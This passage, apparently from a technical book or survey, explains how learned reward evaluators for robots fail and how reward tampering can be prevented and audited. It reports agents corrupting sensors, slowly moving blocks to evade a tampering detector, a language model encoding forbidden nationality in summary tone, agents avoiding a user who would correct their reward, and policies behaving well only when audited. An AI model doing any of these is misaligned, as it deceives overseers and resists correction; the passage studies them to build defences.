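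Their method, VICE, takes its failures from the policy. It runs the policy, trains the classifier to separate the user's examples from what the policy has just done, updates the policy and repeats. If the policy finds a state that fools the classifier, that state appears in the next batch of negative examples and its score should fall. Some of these negatives will be real successes once the policy improves, which VICE allows for by giving the classifier a fixed form:

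D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and p is the learned estimate of how well the state and action fit the user's examples. The reward comes from p. If the policy learns to match the examples, D settles at one half, but p can still be high for a success.

VICE needed millions of steps and, for images, about 50,000 examples of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced this to 80 examples and 25 to 75 questions to a person. At fixed intervals, their method takes the picture the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks the person whether it shows a success. Asking about the pictures the classifier was least certain about worked less well. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the errors it exploits are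 among the pictures the classifier scores highest.

They tried four versions on a real robot arm, with ten trials per task:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Human answers only | Policy data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials give only rough percentages, but the fixed classifier failed at all three tasks. The version with both remedies learned each task in one to four hours.

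### How accurate the newer evaluators are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. These general-purpose models are no longer current, so the ranking has probably changed. Accuracy depended heavily on the robot and the scene. For example, RoboReward's error on one two-armed robot was 1.39.

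They then used the scores as rewards on a real arm. Its starting policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials. After training, it succeeded in 75% of trials when a person had supplied the rewards, 50% with RoboReward and 10% with Gemini. For opening a drawer, the success rate rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45%, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

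This is good evidence that benchmark accuracy helps in choosing an evaluator. But an average error counts a 4 given to a perfect result the same as a 5 given to a near miss. Underrating the perfect result probably slows learning a little, while overrating the near miss rewards the policy for it.

### The same video with a different instruction

Rewording the instruction can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, took videos from RoboReward's benchmark and generated 21,673 rewordings of their instructions, using three language models to discard any that changed the meaning. They counted how often the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

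The hardest rewordings described a goal instead of an action, or the reverse, as in "the radish is in the bowl" for "put the radish in the bowl". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores to 61% of the videos with these rewordings, and GPT-5.1 to 30%. The two RoboReward models contradicted themselves on 9% and 11%, though they had the advantage of training on data from the same collections as the benchmark. Neither a larger model nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped.

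A model can score videos consistently and still be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory scores to only 5% of videos when the rewording just swapped words for synonyms, but its scores were off by a full point on average. Still, consistency seems to matter for choosing between episodes. Jeung and colleagues had three models with nearly equal average errors each pick the best of 20 episodes. The least consistent model's picks had a true average score of 3.22, barely better than the 3.16 from random choice, while the most consistent model's picks averaged 3.98.

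Averaging the scores over several rewordings helped but required more queries. Training a small model to give the same score for every wording cut its contradictions on the hardest rewordings from 20% of videos to 6%.

The instruction usually stays the same during training, so the policy wouldn't receive contradictory rewards for the same behaviour. But by choosing one wording, the designer also chooses one of several possible reward functions, perhaps without realising it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, propose a way to make that choice deliberately. When they trained a simulated robot on an assembly task with an ordinary vision-language model as the evaluator, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task, because the model kept signalling success too early.

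In their method, Demo2Reward, a second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction. The evaluator tries each version on clips from a few demonstrations, and the method keeps the version that maximises

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The small weight on the second term makes avoiding false successes the priority. When the task was to pick up a can and place it, the evaluator at first marked 26.1% of the unfinished clips as successes. The new instruction reduced this to zero, but the share of real successes it recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. In a reward channel, avoiding false successes is usually worth missing some real ones. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the tuned instruction worked about as well as training with a hand-written success test.

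The tuning may stop working if the lighting or camera position changes. The unfinished clips also come from successful demonstrations, so they don't show a robot performing the right action on the wrong object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, published in October 2026, examines that failure. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. If it fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 millimetres further, the researchers call it a wrong-object failure. They determine these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

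The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. In most runs the reward came from a learned evaluator, and in control runs it came from the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer.

| Source of the reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
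|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both rates rose in all five training runs with Robometer, so the success rate alone would have made the training appear to work. The published recipe ends an episode once the success score passes 0.6. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

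The researchers also ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the control policies in 10.0%, and the Robometer policies in 24.2%. Their success rates were 10.8%, 20.0% and 17.5% respectively. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer rates between the Robometer and control policies is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the Robometer policies probably open the wrong drawer more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

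### How a good accuracy figure hid the error

A common measure of an evaluator is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the evaluator separates successes from failures perfectly. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks fairly good.

But the failures were of two very different kinds. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, at 0.914, but hardly separated them from wrong-object failures, at 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

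(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The easy cases make up 83% of the weight in the overall figure, so it would still have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success.

To find the cause, the researchers scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so the instruction clearly affected them. But with "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than videos in which it opened the top one (0.60). Robometer had apparently learned to recognise that a drawer was being opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward made the same mistake. Robometer evidently didn't learn to tell the drawers apart from its pairs of videos from different tasks. *CriticHack* recommends adding training examples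 in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

Many training methods discourage the policy from moving too far from where it started. In the standard mathematical version, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. The best solution has a simple form:

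new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to sum to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further to raise the score.

This example uses the drawer policy's starting shares, a β of 0.5, and made-up scores that are the same for every episode in a category.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score / β) | Share × factor | New share |
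|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 22.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.927 | 48.2% |

Dividing each entry in the fifth column by the column's total, 1.922, gives the new shares. Success rises by about 12 points, and wrong-object failure also rises, by about 8, even though its score is lower. The shares of the other failures fall. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all episodes, which is 0.28 here.

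Stronger optimisation makes it matter more which outcome scores highest. If the scores for success (0.60) and wrong-object failure (0.55) were swapped and β were 0.02, wrong-object failures would make up about 91% of the total and success would fall to 9%. Something similar happened when training could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

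The formula can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas real training can produce new ones. It gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures when applied to the actual scores of the starting episodes. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively. The researchers had chosen β to match the rise in reward from training, so the formula's results weren't a pure forecast.

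The researchers made real forecasts for a second task, in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy instead of the target, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, whichever cube that was. With a nearly red decoy in that position, the researchers predicted more wrong-object stacks, which rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the cubes, they predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. The result for a third arrangement, which also included a blue decoy, matched their prediction too.

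### Checking an evaluator before training

To apply this rule, the operator runs the starting policy once on a set of test episodes, labels each outcome, and scores all the episodes with the proposed evaluator. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 episodes in these studies, while one training run took 5,040. It was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

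On a real robot, a person has to label the videos and decide which outcomes to compare with each other. In the arrangement with the swapped cubes, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52, above the overall average of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. Comparing wrong-object stacks with all episodes would have raised a false alarm.

The check also depends on someone thinking of the right category of failure, and on the starting policy producing enough examples of it. The parcel robot's operator might label episodes in which the robot shelves the wrong parcel but not think of parcels shelved upside down. A failure that first appears halfway through training would be missing from the test episodes. Training therefore still needs independent checks of what the robot did, which a later section covers.

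### Removing the wrong object from the picture

When the check fails, *CriticHack* proposes a fix for training in simulation. After each episode, the computer puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, renders the images again and gives them to the same evaluator. If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets little credit for moving it.

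With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9. These results were almost the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

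Redrawing the pictures without moving anything back didn't help. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, cut successes from 88 to 25. The starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore the positions of objects, so it can't correct rewards from a real camera during training on a physical robot. Somebody also has to identify the objects the instruction names. Because the repair hides all movement of other objects, it doesn't penalise a robot for knocking them about while completing the task.

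### Testing the result by touch

Some results can't be judged from a picture. A loose bottle cap can look like a tight one, and a better vision model can't recover information that the camera never captured. In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) trained evaluators that handle the result before scoring it. One pulls on a door to see whether it is locked, another pokes a tower of blocks, and a third tries to loosen a screw.

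Training starts with VICE, which produces an image classifier D and a first policy for the task. The evaluator is a second policy. It practises on physical examples of success supplied by the user and on the first policy's results, which serve as failures. It earns reward for actions after which the classifier can tell the two apart. The task policy then trains with this reward at the end of each episode:

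R = D(o_T) + λ D(o*)

Here o_T is the view when the task policy finishes, o* is the view after the evaluator's test, and λ, set to 1,000, gives the test far more weight than the first view. Once trained, the evaluator can also check the robot's work during deployment and have the robot try again.

| Task | VICE, pictures only | Trained with a physical test | Physical test also used to retry |
|---|---|---|---|
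| Lock a door (simulated) | 3% | 64% | 96% |
| Stack blocks of unequal weight (simulated) | 31% | 85% | 88% |
| Tighten a screw (real robot) | 2% | 82% | 99% |

Huang and colleagues chose these tasks because pictures fail to show whether they were done correctly. They found little or no benefit from the method where a camera can see the result properly. The method also needs real objects in a finished state. One tightened screw was enough, but the block task took about 7,000 stable towers, partly because testing a stable tower can knock it down.

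A push would show the parcel robot's operator whether the shelf holds a solid object or only a reflection. It wouldn't show whether the object is the right parcel, just as pulling on an open drawer wouldn't show which drawer the instruction referred to. The final score still comes from a camera, so a camera facing the wrong bay could defeat this evaluator too.

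## Training the agent so that tampering does not pay

Seals, signatures and extra sensors make the measurement channel harder to corrupt, but the robot would still gain reward by corrupting it. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 analysis of reward tampering, doubt that isolation or encryption will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get past most defences. They look for objectives under which the agent gains nothing by tampering. Their paper sets out the assumptions behind each idea, though most of the ideas are older.

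### Planning with today's reward function

Suppose the parcel robot could lower its classifier's success threshold. An ordinary agent would gain from this, because whichever reward function is running later will score its later work. Let Θ^R_t stand for the reward function's settings at time t, such as the classifier's weights and threshold. At time k, an ordinary agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

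R(S_{k+1}; Θ^R_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ^R_{k+2}) + …

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite themselves, proposed a different objective. The agent predicts where its actions will lead and scores the predicted states with the function it has now:

R(S_{k+1}; Θ^R_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ^R_k) + …

A lower threshold would change Θ^R_{k+1}, which no longer appears in the sum, so the change brings no extra reward.

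However, the settings still affect what the agent does later. Everitt and colleagues show why this matters in another version of their rocks and diamonds world. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for rocks and for diamonds in the goal area, and the agent can flip either by stepping on a tile. The settings wrongly reward rocks at first, but a user corrects them if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. An agent that plans with its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent collects diamonds.

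An agent that foresees corrections to its reward function protects the function from accidental changes, but it also resists legitimate ones. Operators will want to retrain a warehouse classifier when the packaging changes, so an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function looks like the better design there.

Both designs assume that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption would fail if, for example, a supervisor read the threshold and treated the robot differently because of it. They also require the reward to depend on the state of the world, not on the settings themselves. The main practical difficulty is that the agent has to predict what the reward function scores. If the function scores camera pictures, the agent has to predict pictures well enough for the function to score them.

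### Rejecting experience that would change the goal

Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea into a working algorithm, Modification-Considering Value Learning, for agents that learn from a replay buffer. The agent keeps a learned model of the reward. When a new reward differs clearly from the model's prediction, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores n steps of each copy's behaviour with the reward model and value estimates the agent has now:

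score = R̂_0 + γR̂_1 + … + γ^{n−1}R̂_{n−1} + γ^n Q_n

R̂_t is the predicted reward at step t, Q_n is the estimated return from step n on, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the algorithm discards that experience.

The researchers tested this on four grid worlds and on the three simulated robots described earlier, whose rewards included a hidden button or a faulty sensor. On all seven tasks, the agent ended up performing about as well as one trained on the true reward. Discarding suspicious experience worked better than storing it with a penalty. The robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

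The method needs a starting set of experience that contains no tampering. Without it, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. The parcel robot's operator could collect such a set while someone watched the shelf. But if the reward model already values the wrong thing, as it would for the boat that earned points by circling, the algorithm has no basis for rejecting more experience of the same kind.

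### When the function is sound and its input is false

Planning with the current reward function doesn't protect the camera. If the robot predicts that a knock will turn the camera towards a full bay, the current classifier and threshold will still give the predicted picture a 1. A good planner might find this plan without having tried it.

One of Opryshko and colleagues' grid worlds shows the same gap. An agent waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Their algorithm prevented this tampering only when they gave it a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. The faulty sensors on the simulated robots were an easier case because the agent could still predict its own movements correctly.

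Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies for false inputs. One is to calculate the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. An evaluator that sees the entire episode, not only the latest picture, might detect that the view swung from one bay to another just after the elbow moved. A suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent for following that policy. In the fake-diamond world, it would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping.

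That proof helps little in practice, because a designer who already knows the right actions can program them directly. A useful reward function has to recognise success achieved in many ways, including some the designer never thought of, from observations the robot may have corrupted. History-based rewards also can't protect the reward function itself, because once the agent has replaced it, the original no longer determines the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with planning under the current reward function.

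The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world. Many agents maintain a belief state, B_t, which summarises their past actions and observations so that they can predict what they will observe next. The reward function scores this summary in place of the picture:

R_t = R(B_t; Θ^R)

If the parcel robot's model is good, it will represent the new picture as a result of the turned camera and the original shelf as still empty, so the robot gets no reward for turning the camera.

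This assumes that the reward function can read the belief state correctly. In a neural network, the belief may be thousands of unlabelled numbers, and further training can change what they mean. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour under the second. The agent must therefore also plan with its current model, or it could gain by changing how it represents the world.

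The observations must also show the true state at least some of the time. In the fake-diamond world, the agent starts with a clear view and can later remove the fakes, so tracking the real diamonds helps it predict what it will see. If the warehouse camera turned away from the original shelf for good, the model could predict its pictures without knowing anything about that shelf. A second camera or a scale would help, because the model would still need to track the parcels to predict the new sensor's readings.

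### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Everitt and colleagues offer theory and call for experiments. Kumar and colleagues built a simulator, REALab, to make such experiments possible. A program encodes the reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads that distance a moment later. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other, the base, corrupts every later reading. The researchers can measure tampering directly by comparing the value the program wrote with the value the agent read.

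They point out that real robot installations often keep the computer that calculates the reward physically separate from the robot. The blocks are therefore a better model of parts the robot can still reach, such as a camera on a post.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests several training methods on one task in REALab. The agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door. The door leads to a large apple worth 10 points, and collecting it ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the written and observed values ever differ by more than 10.

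An ordinary learner tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks earned an average true return of 14.8. It still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, which suggests how often an agent knocks them by accident.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues' remedy first replaces rewards with approval. A supervisor rates an action according to all its expected consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating now. But if the agent asks for a rating of the action it is taking, and that action also disturbs the blocks, the disturbance can inflate the rating.

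Decoupled approval separates the two. The policy draws two actions independently, carries one out, and asks the supervisor about the other, which is called the query. Only the query's rating is used for learning. The agent observes

observed rating = δ(s, k) + c

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true rating of query k in state s, and c is the error that the action actually taken has introduced.

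For example, suppose the parcel robot can either shelve a parcel, which has a true rating of 1, or knock the camera, which has a true rating of 0. Knocking the camera adds 5 to the reported rating. If the robot does each half the time, the reported rating is off by 2.5 on average.

| Action | Rating if the robot asks about the action it takes | Average rating if it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
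| Shelve the parcel | 1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Knock the camera | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |

With separate queries, the error raises both ratings equally, so shelving the parcel stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. Their version for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, needs a correction for how often the agent queries each one.

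| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. Agents trained this way tampered when collecting apples brought them close to the blocks, but didn't seek the blocks out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced the rate to that of accidental knocks.

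The experiment's setup favored the method because the ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The agents took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor couldn't provide that many ratings, and may find it hard to rate an action without seeing its results.

The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, which the researchers think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails when an action raises its own rating more than others. Suppose the robot turns the supervisor's camera towards the full bay, and the supervisor concludes that turning the camera gets parcels shelved. The supervisor will then give higher ratings to queries about turning the camera, even if those queries are separate from the action taken.

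### Penalties from a tampering detector

A simpler idea is to detect tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering, and it detected every case in a test on an agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended any episode in which the detector's confidence that tampering had occurred exceeded 50%.

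The new agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. The detector's earlier accuracy did not predict this, because no agent had yet been trained against it. The researchers suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a policy, and combining any penalty with a method that removes the incentive to tamper.

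### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA*, researchers at Google DeepMind address tampering that takes several steps to pay off. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't appear in the objective, so the agent gains nothing from preparing to collect false ones later. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the preparation as tampering, as long as it doesn't look useful for the task.

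In Camera Dropbox, the grid world described earlier, an agent can block a camera with one box and then collect reward for pushing every box into a hole. Each step also reduces the reward by 0.01. For the ideal version of approval, the researchers worked out a policy that does the task properly and used the return that policy would earn from the next position.

Suppose the agent is five steps from pushing in the first box. A step in either direction carries a penalty of 0.01. A step along the proper route leads to a position worth 0.96, for a total of 0.95. A step away, towards blocking the camera, leads to a position worth 0.94, for a total of 0.93. The extra point for a second box would come later, so it can't make up the difference.

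*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculated the final rates from data the DeepMind team had released, without repeating their training. It also tested learned approval in place of ideal approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera and collects extra reward | Does the task as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
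| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | About 88% |

MONA training removed tampering even when the DeepMind team started with a policy that always blocked the camera, so it did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick. Letting the agent plan further ahead brought tampering back, but the agent could safely plan further when blocking the camera took more boxes. This suggests another benefit of mounting a warehouse camera well away from the arm, since reaching it would take more steps.

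### Where the approval comes from

Ideal approval came from a policy that already knew how to do the task. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of tampering. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. His best run, published in March 2026, used 512 training examples for the classifiers and 1,536 training steps for the agent, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment.

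The absence of tampering in that run is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath warns, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the tampering back. Most of his results also come from single runs. His classifiers learned from labelled examples of tampering, which loses part of MONA's appeal, since the original method doesn't require anyone to recognise tampering.

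Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. The DeepMind team showed this with a language model that summarised loan applications and then decided whether to grant the loans. The summaries were supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, although using it would have earned more reward. When the team based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after finishing the task, the model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, if the parcel robot's overseer waited to see the shelf camera's picture before rating an action, a false picture would again be able to affect the reward.

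An agent that relies on its overseers' foresight may never learn useful methods that would surprise them, because they won't approve a good action without seeing why it is good. In 2025 the DeepMind team did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first.

### Tampering that takes only one step

A short horizon doesn't help when a single action both tampers and collects the reward. If one of the parcel robot's actions is "move the gripper to this position", the robot can hold a parcel in front of the lens in one step. The false picture raises the immediate reward, r^I, without any planning.

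Making the steps smaller would spread that movement over many actions, but an overseer has to judge each one. The walking robot in *A Walk in the Park* acts 20 times a second, far too fast for a person to rate every action. A learned overseer could keep up, but it might make the same kinds of errors as the visual evaluators in the previous section. Larger steps are easier for people to judge, but each one leaves more room for tampering. The DeepMind team recommends the largest step the overseer can evaluate accurately.

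A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged from a single camera view whether a robot hand was holding an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. People who approve the parcel robot's actions would need a view that the robot can't obstruct.

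No known study has tested these remedies on a physical robot. All the experiments described here used simulations or language models, and the clearest successes relied on approval from something that already knew how to do the task.

Uesato and colleagues describe an arrangement that might suit a slow robot, although they consider it impractical in general. A person rates each action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out, so the action can't corrupt its own rating. At one parcel a minute, a supervisor would rate 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift. But the supervisor would rate plans such as "put this parcel in bay four", and a separate controller would have to turn each plan into arm movements. If that controller learns from the shelf camera, it can still earn reward by knocking the camera out of position.

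## Auditing the channel while the agent is running

A supervisor can approve every plan and still not know whether the shelf camera is accurate in the third week of training. To find out, the operator has to pick some rewarded episodes, go to the shelf and look. If the episodes are picked properly, fairly few visits are enough to put an upper bound on how many rewards are false.

### Choosing what to check

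A computer should choose the episodes to audit at random, because people tend to pick convenient ones. A supervisor who checks only the first twenty parcels of the morning would miss a camera that the robot's elbow knocks in the afternoon. The computer should choose each episode after it ends but before anybody resets the shelf. If it chose earlier, the auditor could enter the aisle during the episode, and the policy might behave differently with someone there.

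Most of the checks should go to rewarded episodes, since every false success is one of them. Suppose 2% of all episodes are false successes and the robot earns a reward in half of all episodes. Then 4% of rewarded episodes are false successes, and checking 75 of them is about as likely to find a false success as checking 150 episodes drawn from the full set. The audit should still include a few unrewarded episodes, because they reveal successes that the evaluator missed and keep the auditor from knowing what answer to expect.

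The auditor has to establish the outcome without using any part of the reward channel. At the parcel shelf, the auditor could read the label with a handheld scanner. Replaying the evaluator's video isn't an independent check, because if the camera faces the wrong bay, the video will mislead the auditor too.

The audit results should also stay out of the reward. When Uesato and colleagues penalised an agent using a tampering detector, it learned movements that the detector missed. A policy rewarded for passing audits could similarly learn any behaviour that passes the handheld scan, such as turning a label outwards on the wrong parcel.

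### How many audits are enough

Let p be the share of false successes among the episodes in the draw, and n the number of audits. The chance of finding at least one false success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2% and n is 150, the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance at other values of p. The last column assumes that the parcel robot attempts 480 parcels in a shift and the operator audits 30 of them.

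| Share of false successes | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Shifts at 30 audits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 |
| 5% | 59 | 2 |
| 2% | 149 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

Audits therefore catch large failures sooner than small ones. If the camera turns and every later reward is false, the next audit will reveal it, after about 16 episodes on average. A fault that affects 2% of episodes takes an average of 50 audits to detect, or more than a shift and a half. Physics-based alarms and seal inspections may find some of these faults sooner.

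### Mistaken auditors and recognisable audits

The formula assumes that the auditor is always right. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that formal safety engineering always assumes human fallibility, and an audit should too. If an auditor spots only a share s of the false successes, the chance of finding one becomes

1 − (1 − s·p)^n

With s at 70% and p at 2%, 150 audits have an 88% chance of finding a false success, and it takes 213 to restore the chance to 95%. Auditors can also reject real successes. If they do so 1% of the time, 150 audits have more than a 75% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a second person should confirm each finding. The operator can estimate both error rates by occasionally setting up a shelf in a known state and checking what the auditor reports.

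The formula also assumes that the agent can't tell which episodes the operator will audit. If the policy does the task properly in those episodes and only those, no number of audits will find anything. A policy can develop this behavior without intending to, just as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs.

Volkswagen did something similar on purpose when it built diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) recounts that, after enforcement began in 2015, regulators also started measuring emissions on the road and comparing the two results. It proposes a similar test for AI models, based on thirty documented cases. The tester changes one possible cue at a time. If the model relies on that cue to recognise a test, its behaviour should change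 sharply, while changes to unrelated cues should have little effect. The protocol still needs experimental validation. In the warehouse, the operator could compare the rate of false successes with and without a person standing in the aisle, using a hidden instrument to check the shelf both times.

People can also defeat an audit. A shift manager who hears which episode the computer has drawn could put the parcel on the shelf before the auditor arrives, or hand over video of a different episode. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies a software version of the second trick, in which a developer gives the auditor a model's response to a different input from the one requested. The study trains a detector on honest and manipulated responses from 1,500 small models, then tests it on models it has not seen. For the parcel robot, signed readings that include a counter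 and a time would make it harder to substitute another episode.

### What a clean result means

Suppose 150 audits find no false successes. If the true share of false successes were 2% or more, this result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit on that share is about 2% at 95% confidence. When n audits find none, this limit is approximately 3/n.

The true share of false rewards could still be 1%, since 150 audits would then find none about 22% of the time. At that rate, the robot would be adding four or five false rewards to its replay buffer every shift. Finding one false reward in 150 audits raises the upper limit to about 3%, but more usefully, it gives the operator a case to investigate.

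A clean result applies only to the period the episodes came from. The policy keeps changing during training, so last month's audits provide little evidence about today's behaviour. With 30 audits a shift, the operator can keep a running result for the last five shifts.

Retraining and auditing until a policy passes can make the audit misleading, even if its results never enter the reward. A policy with 2% false successes has about a 5% chance of passing an audit of 150 episodes. If every policy an operator audits is this bad, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first 14 will pass. The operator should report every audit, including the failures, and use a larger sample after each failure.

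### Looking for tampering in every episode

Thirty audits a shift leave 450 episodes unchecked. A trained detector could examine all of them, but the operator would have to train it without knowing which of the episodes' rewards were false.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this problem with text in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The trusted examples are simple, and their measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted examples, the measurements sometimes don't match, and the detector never receives the true answers during training. A real positive is an example in which every measurement is positive and the outcome happened. A fake positive has the same measurements, but the outcome did not happen, like a false success at the shelf.

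| Dataset | Question | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond still in the vault after a short program has run? | The shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | The program leaves a decoy or rewrites the checks |
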